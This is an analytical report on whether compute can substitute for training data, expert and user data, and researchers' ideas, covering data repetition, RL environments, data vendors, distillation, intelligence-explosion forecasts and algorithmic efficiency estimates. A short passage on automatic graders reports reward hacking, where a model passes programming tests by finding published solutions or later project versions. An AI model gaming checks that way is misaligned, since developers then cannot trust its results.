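Adding generated data prevents the collapse in this example but doesn't improve on the original estimate, because the generated measurements contain no new information about the world. Language models can do better because one round of training doesn't extract everything from a text. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model clearly outperformed the first. One theory is that the new model combines what the first model learned with what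 it learns itself, much like a small ensemble.

This experiment covers a single round in which the researchers knew exactly which text was human. Developers crawling today's web don't know that. They can keep older archives in the training mixture, but these don't cover new events.

### How much text compute can buy

For a model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to the number of epochs, so the formulas for repetition show how much new text extra compute can replace. The next table gives the amount of unrepeated text that would help the model as much as the original text and its repeats together, as a multiple of the text available. The middle column uses Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, and the last uses Qin and colleagues' constants for the largest model they trained, with 600 million parameters and 20 distinct tokens per parameter.

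| Epochs, and multiple of compute | Equivalent text, 2023 formula | Equivalent text, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × | 1.9 × |
| 4 | 3.7 × | 3.1 × |
| 16 | 10.5 × | 4.9 × |
| Unlimited | 16 × | 5.0 × |

For up to about four epochs, using compute to repeat text works almost as well as training on new text. Beyond that, the formulas give different estimates of how much repetition helps, and the gap is wider for larger models. In Qin and colleagues' formula, the most that repetition can add falls as models grow. At 70 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the models they tested, unlimited repetition would add the equivalent of only about 57 percent more text.

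Chai and Xiong dispute part of this. They found that model size hardly affects the value of a repeat if training per parameter stays the same. They also found that more training per parameter makes repeats more valuable, whereas Qin and colleagues found the opposite. Chai and Xiong measured the value by comparison with models trained on new text, and they argue that estimating it from a fitted formula, as Qin and colleagues did, magnifies small errors. Their method is more direct, but they used no weight decay, while Qin and colleagues tuned it. The disagreement matters a lot for frontier companies, but neither group tested models anywhere near frontier size.

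Extra compute can also be used to train larger models, but studies differ widely on how much of it helps. Chai and Xiong estimate that, with 500 million distinct tokens, loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. This takes about 40 times as much compute as training a model of the size suited to that amount of text for one epoch, and within the range they tested, using more made the result worse. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues still saw gains at around 7,000 times the single-epoch compute. Kim and colleagues used strong regularisation and found no point at which more compute made results worse, though the gains shrank towards a limit.

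In Kim and colleagues' results, the compute needed to make up for limited text rises quickly. Their single model with 1.4 billion parameters went through the text eight times and performed as if it had 2.09 times as much text. Five such models performed as if they had 3.75 times as much, but took ten times the compute, assuming the 16 passes through the text that the ensemble recipe implies. Ten times the compute therefore had the same effect as 1.8 times the text. If new text had been available, a developer following the Chinchilla law could have trained on 1.8 times as much text with about 3.2 times the compute. Beyond that ensemble, even unlimited compute would add only another factor of 1.4.

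The ensemble used about 11,000 times as much compute as a single epoch with a model of the recommended size. The same multiple on 15 trillion tokens would take nearly 10^30 operations, several times the 10^29 that Epoch AI projects for the largest training runs of 2030. A frontier company could supply enough compute to roughly double its effective text by these methods, but not enough for the whole fivefold gain. Better settings might reduce the compute needed. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that existing recommendations fall short because researchers kept the same settings at every scale.

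How much of this trade a company should make depends on what new text costs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) includes the price of data in the calculation. When data is free, the best plan is the one the Chinchilla law gives, and as data becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards smaller datasets and more epochs. If the full fivefold gain carried over to 15 trillion tokens, the lowest possible loss under the published constants would fall from 1.774 to about 1.743, nearly two thirds of the improvement that 300 trillion tokens would bring.

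## Whether compute can replace human experts and users as sources of data

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, but much of that data has to be created. The web contains many finished financial models, for example, but few step-by-step records of how bankers build them. A developer can pay experts to produce such records, collect them from users of its products or try to generate them with an AI model.

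### What experts produce

Experts write demonstrations for the model to imitate, rate its answers, and write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model can use to grade any number of answers. All three kinds of work can go into a reinforcement learning environment, where a model trains on tasks and a grader scores each attempt.

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the setting where those actions take effect, such as a simulated spreadsheet program. A task adds an instruction and a grader, and one simulated program can support hundreds of tasks.

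Demonstrations are most useful when an expert can do a task well but nobody can write a reliable grader for it. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies trailing the frontier tend to prefer demonstrations because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. But a model that only imitates demonstrations needs a new one for each thing it has to learn, while a model trained with reinforcement learning can attempt a task in an environment thousands of times.

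### From an expert's rubric to a model's reward

ChinaTalk explains the process using the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The developer orders an environment from a data vendor, whose engineers build a clone of PowerPoint that a model can operate. The vendor also hires management consultants and designers to decide what makes a good slide deck. These experts write a rubric, grade sample decks and look for faults in the clone.

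The model then attempts the same task many times, and a grader scores each deck against the rubric. Suppose four attempts score 2, 3, 3 and 4 out of 5. A common type of algorithm compares each score with the group's average, here 3, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices behind the best deck more likely and those behind the worst less likely. If all four decks had scored 3, the model would have learned nothing from them, because none would have differed from the average.

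Tasks therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of its attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70 percent. For a task that a model either passes or fails, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure in n attempts is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the success rate. With 64 attempts, this chance is 73 percent if the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, but only 6 percent if it succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. Making 1,000 attempts at the harder task would raise the chance to 63 percent, for about 16 times the compute. A developer can use compute to make up for a badly chosen task, but paying an expert to choose a better one may be much cheaper.

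### Where compute creates new training material

Alignment methods need the least new human work when a program can check the answer. In programming, software can also build the tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how researchers made SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, from 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 public software projects.

An automated process first selected code changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after each change. The process kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed afterwards and no other test broke. It produced 21,336 tasks, about 5 percent of the original number of changes.

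These tasks came from code, fixes and tests that programmers had already written for their own purposes, so nobody had to write the tasks by hand. Another method, SWE-smith, has a model add bugs to working code and keeps the bugs that make an existing test fail. It can produce many more tasks from the same projects, but it still needs projects with good tests. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have bought failed start-ups just for their private code. That code would be worth much less if compute alone could supply realistic programming tasks.

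### Where human judgement sets the limit

An automatic grader rewards whatever passes its test, which may not be what the developer wanted. For example, a model can pass a programming test by searching for the published solution or looking at later versions of the project. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving this resistance takes many rounds of checking.

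Even widely used tasks can contain serious mistakes. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's data industry, reports that OpenAI stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and that 59.4 percent of 138 tasks checked had substantial faults. If a model is trained on faulty tasks, more compute would only optimize it further for the wrong goal.

Some qualities are also hard to test. Many programs may pass the same tests, but an experienced engineer can tell which will be easier to maintain. Developers can put such judgements into rubrics, and a few companies are trying to have models write the rubrics. Kourabi and Patel see a lot of promise in this approach, but people still wrote most rubrics at the start of 2026.

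Training a model in one field also has limited benefits in others. Chetan Rane of the data vendor Scale AI says there is proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). If he is right, a developer needs new expert work for each field it wants to enter, however much compute it has.

A shortage of people to check experts' work may be more of a bottleneck than a shortage of experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't hard, but managing them and controlling quality was. Contractors may secretly use language models for work that a developer is paying humans to do because models can't do it well.

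Data vendors now use a lot of compute themselves. Mercor, one of the largest, spends more on tokens from AI models than on its employees, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). But that comparison leaves out most of the experts, who are contractors. Mercor pays them about two thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 56 percent in 2030, which would leave 44 percent of its revenue going to contractors and other direct costs.

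### Prices and total spending

The vendors' work has moved quickly towards reinforcement learning. Rane told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale AI's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That is one vendor's estimate, but Barber and Denain also found growing demand, especially for environments that simulate office work.

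The next table combines prices from Barber and Denain with Chinese prices from 虎嗅网, converted at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Product | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Clone of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality clone of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with a grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Record of a user's actions, China | $150 to $440 |
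| Record of a complete piece of work, China | About $1,500 |

Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to an environment. Chinese buyers have begun to test what data is worth by training models with and without it, and 虎嗅网 reports that they have blacklisted vendors that supplied poor-quality data. These prices do not show whether the thousandth expert task in a field improves a model as much as the first.

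There are no good statistics on total spending. *Feeding the machine*, an article from December 2025, reports that investors and industry insiders roughly estimate it at more than $10 billion for the year, nearly all of it from about five companies. Inc. Russia reports gross annual revenue, at 2026 rates, of $2 billion at Mercor, over $1 billion at Handshake and $500 million at Micro1. Kourabi and Patel put Surge AI's revenue at close to $1 billion. Together the four vendors come to about $4.5 billion, so smaller vendors and the developers' own data teams would have to account for the rest of the estimate.

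The data consultant Sean Cai gives a much higher estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each laboratory, which AI Engineer (2026) cites without establishing what it includes. Anthropic's accounts make this figure implausible as a measure of purchases from experts. The company had operating costs of roughly $17 billion in the first half of 2026. About $9 billion of this went on compute, and figures from Tom's Hardware imply another $3 billion or so for partner fees and marketing. That left roughly $5 billion for data, salaries and everything else, while Cai's range implies $5 billion to $7.5 billion for data alone for those six months.

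### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They compared the total revenue of the major labelling companies with the total cost of the final training runs of six models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

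The two totals cover very different things. The data total includes vendors' profit margins, simple labelling work and sales to customers that don't build frontier models, but excludes developers' own data teams. The compute total excludes experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Zhu and Kang state that they count only the marginal cost of final runs, but readers of the headline could easily miss how much that choice matters.

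Denain and Wu's estimates can be used for a rough correction. If final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending for all six models, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, research compute would have cost more than ten times as much as the final runs, and human data would have cost about 0.3 times as much as research compute. Even at MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent, human data would have cost 0.7 times as much as research compute.

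Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 indicate that it also appears to have spent more on compute than on human data. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute. Spending on human data could have been only about $5 billion even if Anthropic had paid no salaries, assuming that it counts data as an expense when it buys it.

Zhu and Kang also discuss two smaller projects. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute to train its model MiniMax-M1 on about 140,000 examples. At $100 per human-written example, which is a guess, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model for database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same price. Both projects started from existing models, and these totals exclude the cost of training those models.

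MiniMax-M1 used less than $4 of compute per example. For frontier models, Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 of compute per task from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. At the usual task prices of $200 to $2,000, human work would account for 8 to 45 percent of the combined cost. Human data can therefore cost more than compute for a small team adapting an existing model, even if compute costs more at the frontier.

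At $2,400 of compute per task, a bad task wastes more money than most good tasks cost to buy. Good data therefore becomes more valuable as developers use more compute, as one would expect if data and compute are complements.

### American data in Chinese models

Chinese developers are a useful comparison because American export controls limit their access to chips but not to most training data. Several articles report that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door* traces this figure to two data entrepreneurs, who gave it to Forbes based on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data services in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) found no separate estimate for environments.

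Known sales by individual vendors account for only a small part of the total so far. Mercor gets about 2 percent of its revenue from China, or around $40 million a year at its mid-2026 rate of sales, and AfterQuery gets at least $50 million. The remaining $400 million or so would have to come from Surge AI, Turing and other vendors. ChinaTalk identified at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese labs.

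Buying a tested environment also saves compute. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know they work. One study it cites found that a model's practice attempts take more than 70 percent of the time in reinforcement learning. Avoiding attempts at faulty tasks could therefore save a lot of compute, though nobody has published how much.

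Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* is the researcher Nathan Lambert's account of visiting most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026. Researchers there said that the domestic data industry was poor, that it was often better to build environments themselves, and that a lack of Nvidia chips limited everyone's progress. This suggests that skilled researchers can replace some bought data, and that the shortage of chips at these companies was worse than the shortage of data.

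Dagher wants the American government to restrict data sales to China, partly because four American companies hold over 75 percent of the market by one industry count. But a large market share does not prove that buyers lack alternatives. After Meta took a large stake in Scale AI, several of Meta's competitors mostly stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta from learning about their data needs. Other vendors grew to take Scale's place, and OpenAI began building its own team of experts. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that the vendors have any lasting advantage.

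Data is also much easier to steal than chips, and a company that pays for exclusive data can lose control of it if its supplier is hacked. In March 2026 hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of files from the data supplier Mercor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a copy, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. It isn't clear how much training data the files contained, but Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days.

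### Data from users

Products give developers data that experts can't easily make up. Developers can learn from usage logs which tasks people bring to a model, where it fails and how users correct its output. For example, when a programmer rewrites half of the model's code, developers can see from the changes what was wrong with it.

Companies with little compute can collect such data too. Kourabi and Patel say user data helped Cursor and Windsurf, which make AI tools for programmers, train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources. 虎嗅网 describes a founder with a profitable AI application who asked a friend at the Chinese developer DeepSeek for advice. The friend suggested giving up the product and selling its data.

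Google has an even larger potential source of data in Docs, Sheets, Gmail and Maps, where its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use the software. But Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that Google had not yet made full use of this behaviour to train Gemini, and thought internal politics was a bigger obstacle than technology. Google has also made it harder for other companies to collect data from its services. For this kind of data, access to the interface matters far more than the number of chips.

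Individual users can refuse to let a developer train on their conversations, and business customers are often stricter. According to the research organisation Forethought, the successful sales pitch to companies is "we will never train on your data". The most detailed records of valuable work may therefore pass through a model without becoming training data.

Developers partly make up for the data that companies won't share by hiring those companies' former employees. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that Mercor offers specialists up to $200 an hour to fill out forms and write reports that developers can train on. A former banker can reconstruct how a bank prepares a deal, but without the bank's confidential records. The developer then pays for information that its product may already be processing every day.

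### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can also get training data from a competitor's product, which is called distillation. For example, to improve the slides its model makes, the company can ask a stronger model for many good slide decks and train its own model to imitate them. ChinaTalk notes that this takes far less money and compute than building an environment and running reinforcement learning. The company also gets some of the benefit of the environments its competitor paid for.

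Distillation lets a company that copies a model replace a lot of expert work with a small amount of compute, but it saves much less human work across the field, because experts helped to train the original model. It therefore does more to close the gap between companies than to advance the frontier. Dagher cites an argument by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that distillation also frees some of Chinese developers' limited compute for other work.

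It is hard to tell how much of a model's ability comes from distillation. In ChinaTalk's comparison of two recent models, Mistral Large 4 gained mainly from reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from imitating examples, possibly because Chinese companies distil more. But a model can also imitate examples written by its developer's own experts, so a large gain from imitation doesn't show where the examples came from.

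Rivals can copy a better model only while they have access to it. A developer that restricts access to its model protects its data but loses customers. The leading developer has no better model to copy.

### Forethought's argument about a data bottleneck

Forethought's 2026 essay examines what happens when AI models take over AI research and have no better human examples left to learn from. It considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI models improve AI software faster and faster while compute stays roughly constant. Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it from accelerating.

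The essay distinguishes three data shortages a developer may face: quantity (more data of a kind it already has), quality (better examples of the same skills), and coverage (examples of skills missing from its data).

Forethought thinks the quantity of data matters least. Software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so it does not depend on ever larger datasets. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

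Quality is harder because of what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers can raise data quality fairly cheaply by filtering out bad text or recording skilled people, but only up to the level of the best human work. Beyond that, models have to produce better examples themselves. A model can think about a problem for a long time and then train on its best answer, or practise on problems that are easier to check than to solve. Experts already build environments for tasks they could not do themselves. Forethought expects such methods to work, but more slowly than copying people.

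Training data will be scarce for new research techniques that AI models invent. Today's models learned how the transformer works from millions of articles, discussions and programs, but nobody will have written about a technique that a model discovered last week. One paper about it would not be enough, because models still need far more examples than people do. Developers would have to produce many varied examples or find training methods that need fewer. Forethought calls this extra work a paradigm tax.

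According to Forethought, data shortages make each step of AI progress take longer but don't change whether each step is faster than the last. Suppose the step from human-level AI to somewhat better AI would take four months, and the next step one month. If a lack of good data makes both take 50 percent longer, they take six months and six weeks, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

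### When a shortage would stop acceleration

This conclusion follows only if the shortage slows every step by about the same factor. If each step would normally take a fraction r of the time of the one before, and the slowdown grows by a factor of g with each step, then each step takes r × g times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only while r × g is below 1.

The table adds different handicaps to Chan and colleagues' forecast, in which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The handicaps are illustrative.

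| Effect of the data shortage | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 0.4 months | 18 months |
| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 6.8 months | 0.6 months | 26 months |
| Each doubling is 10% harder than the last | 4.5 months | 0.9 months | 23 months |
| Each doubling is 20% harder than the last | 4.5 months | 2.0 months | 31 months |
| Each doubling is 40% harder than the last | 4.5 months | 7.9 months | 60 months |

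Acceleration stops once each doubling is about 32 percent harder than the last. In Forethought's example, where the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, the handicap would have to quadruple to stop the acceleration. Forethought's conclusion is therefore safer if the underlying acceleration is strong.

The handicap could grow if checking answers became harder as models improved. A program can verify a proof that no person understands, but it can't easily check whether a research plan is well judged. If each generation of models needed longer experiments to test its ideas, the cost of useful data would keep rising.

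The historical estimates may also be too optimistic. Forethought acknowledges that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the return to research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research and its research effort grew in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, progress would accelerate only if the return were above 1. But if half of past progress came from human data that more advanced models could no longer use, and nothing replaced that data, the return would be between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress would slow.

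Forethought reasons similarly about compute. It accepts that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast without larger training runs, the estimated return should be halved, which could prevent an intelligence explosion. For data, it instead assumes that models can keep producing improvements using a higher but stable amount of resources. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but has much less evidence behind it in other parts of research.

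Some evidence supports Forethought's view. In many areas, data is already nearly as good as the best human work, and progress there may not have slowed, which would suggest that this ceiling has little effect. If data has become harder to improve as it approached that level, progress might even accelerate more easily once models had passed it. The paradigm tax could also shrink if models learned as efficiently as people, because they would then need only a few examples of a new technique.

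Researchers need good judgement about new ideas, and a reader's comment on the essay suggests that models may be unable to acquire it quickly enough until they learn about as efficiently as people. If so, the explosion might not begin until after the improvement in learning efficiency that Forethought expects it to produce. Forethought also thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are plenty of examples of code but few of good research judgement.

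### Data for the rest of the economy

After an intelligence explosion, models would still need to learn how particular jobs work, but Forethought expects this to be quick because a learning method developed on one kind of task often works on others. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, a model would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

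That estimate depends on companies agreeing to share their data. Many would refuse if the resulting model also helped their competitors. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay them more than they expect to earn on their own, or train a separate model that only they could use.

Even a very rich buyer could fail to get every company to sell its data. Forethought shows this with three imaginary suppliers of bread, butter and cheese, each earning $1 a year. If all three sold their data, their industry would earn $9, or $3 each. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third could demand $4 of that because its data would now be the scarce input. Each company would rather be the one that holds out, so a deal that would benefit all of them might never happen. More compute would make the data more valuable, but would also raise the price the last company could demand.

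## Whether efficiency gains come from ideas, better data or more compute

A company that runs short of data or chips can also look for algorithms that need less of both. Each generation of language models has matched the one before with much less training compute, and forecasters usually attribute the saving to better algorithms. If the saving comes from researchers' ideas, there is a strong case that talent is a separate input. The case is weaker if an idea helps only in very large training runs, or if researchers need thousands of compute-intensive experiments to find it, because the gain also depends on compute. Some of the saving may also come from better data.

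### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model from 2026 matches one from 2025 with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

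*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several older estimates. The table expresses them as yearly gains.

| What researchers compared | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to reach a fixed accuracy in classifying images | 2.5 × | 1.4–8 × |
| Pretraining compute of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, at fixed performance | 2.7 × | 1.8–6.3 × |
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 × | 1.5–6.8 × |

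The claim that efficiency triples every year usually comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 models. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, using a scale that merges many benchmarks. As a check, the paper looks for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and the results vary widely. It also warns that carelessly annualising a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would give a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

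In 2026 rumours put the efficiency gain inside AI companies at tenfold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how a company would calculate such a number. The company would estimate how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match its new model's performance, then divide that by the compute the new model used.

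The rise from three to ten is poor evidence that algorithms are improving faster. The 2024 estimate covers pretraining up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, while a scale built on benchmarks also measures gains from post-training. The tenfold figure has no published data behind it.

### Dividing the credit

An analyst can divide the growth of effective compute between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of e, compute's share of the growth is

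ln c / (ln c + ln e).

The next table assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from more compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × | 12 × | 56% | 44% |
| 6 × | 24 × | 44% | 56% |
| 10 × | 40 × | 38% | 62% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing fivefold a year. At that rate, compute's share would be 59 percent if efficiency improved threefold a year and 41 percent if it improved tenfold. Whether compute contributes more than efficiency therefore depends on the rate of efficiency gains, which is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

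The calculation also treats efficiency as something that would have improved by the same amount if training runs had stayed the same size.

### Ideas that pay only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took well-known improvements from 2012 to 2023, switched them on and off in small language models and measured how much compute each one saved. Together the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, while the 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over the same period.

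The group then trained models of many sizes to see whether the savings grew with compute. Most grew little, but there was a large exception, the change from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which compare all the tokens in a passage at once. A transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage is larger in bigger runs.

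The effect of such a difference grows quickly with compute. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^−α for LSTMs and C^−β for transformers, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to C^(β/α − 1). If β is 1.2 times α, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the transformer's advantage about four times as large. The measured gain from the same idea therefore depends on how much compute the developer has.

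Gundlach and colleagues combined their experiments with other published results and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain at the training compute of 2023. The change to transformers supplied 72 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. All the changes whose value grows with compute together supplied a factor of 2,700, or 89 percent on the same scale. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain was only about 20-fold, so somebody without access to large clusters would have seen slow progress over the 11 years studied.

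Another of these changes was new advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended using much more text, in what became known as the Chinchilla law. The two approaches are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but the Chinchilla approach is more efficient above them. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the gain stays below tenfold across much of the range in use today, and developers benefited only if they had been following the older advice. Later work traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of the experiments. The Chinchilla approach is counted as an improvement in algorithms, even though finding it took larger training runs and using it took more text.

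The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model faster, gives evidence on the other side. The target and hardware stay the same, and only the training method can change. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps. Ideas can evidently improve efficiency at small scale when people look for them there. But some of the time saved comes from code that keeps the chips busier rather than from needing fewer operations. METR also cautions that such problems often do not resemble frontier research, where the algorithms are already highly optimised.

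Scale dependence matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over research while the stock of chips hardly grows. Davidson accepts that it counts against a rapid acceleration under those conditions but expects the effect to be small, and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. If it had used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 algorithms could have matched that model with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain without any growth in compute is 2.5-fold.

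The remaining factor of 1.3 appears only when better algorithms are combined with a larger training run, so it can't be credited to either alone. Compute accounts for 48 percent of the year's progress if this factor is credited to algorithms, and 60 percent if it is credited to compute.

Davidson calls the correction small because companies probably compare models built a few months apart, when compute has not grown much. But in the example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which also lowers the estimated return to research. Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate of that return would drop from 1.2 to 0.9, too low for fully automated research to keep accelerating. Estimates based on a decade of growing compute may need a larger correction than those based on a few months. Companies could resolve this by training their newest algorithms at last year's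 scale and publishing the result, as Davidson asks them to.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Efficiency figures measure how much compute a developer saved, whatever the reason. If a team removes bad pages from its training text and the model then reaches the old score with half the operations, measured efficiency doubles even though the training algorithm is the same. Training on well-made practice tasks likewise reduces the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score.

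Some of these gains also depend on compute that isn't counted. When a developer generates training text with an existing model, the compute used to generate it isn't included in the new model's training run. For Olmo 3, generating data took more than three times as many chip-hours as the final training runs. An analyst who counted only those runs would have credited algorithms with a saving that came partly from the compute used to generate data. Similarly, a company that trains on the answers of a rival's model may match that model with far less compute, mostly because the rival already used the compute to develop it.

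A good algorithm can also ease a shortage of data by reducing how much a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that models learn more from each token. Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe is a counterexample, because it saves compute by using more text.

The share of efficiency gains that comes from better data is unknown. If data accounted for half of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, data and ideas would each have improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.7. With compute growing fourfold a year, compute would account for 56 percent of total progress, and data and ideas for 22 percent each. Researchers' ideas would then be a much smaller part of the total than the term "algorithmic progress" usually suggests, although researchers also decide which data to filter, buy or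 generate.

### What it costs to find an idea

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that each 1 percent of extra speed took roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. The contest's 33-fold gain is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1 percent. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but at that rate the whole contest would have taken about 5,600 hours, or three years of one person's work.

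A failed idea wastes little compute in this contest because a trial takes minutes on a few chips. Ideas that show their value only in large models bring larger rewards, but failures waste much more compute because researchers have to run large experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a version of the production function in which the elasticity of substitution is 1:

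software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In Tadepalli's formula, doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds up progress by 46 percent. Doubling research compute alone speeds it up by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles the pace. Tadepalli took the exponents from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. They are rough guesses, though Tadepalli argues that the conclusion does not depend on the exact formula.

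If research compute and labour grow at the same rate, the formula attributes 45 percent of each efficiency gain to compute. Adding this to the direct effect of larger training runs raises compute's share of progress from 56 to 76 percent at threefold efficiency gains, and from 38 to 66 percent at tenfold gains. The share would be higher if research compute grew faster than the research workforce. On this accounting, compute can be the main input even when algorithmic progress is rapid.

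Tadepalli applies the argument to METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed more than half of this acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not research compute, which a company would want to increase once AI made its researchers more productive. Including that increase brings AI's share below half. But Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and the company has not published how its research compute grew.

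### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the companies' efficiency from released models. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post that proposed limits on development based partly on loss. It tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the best recent models.

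Anthropic replied with its own figures in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists both companies' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The companies measured loss on different test text, so only losses from the same company can be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
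| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
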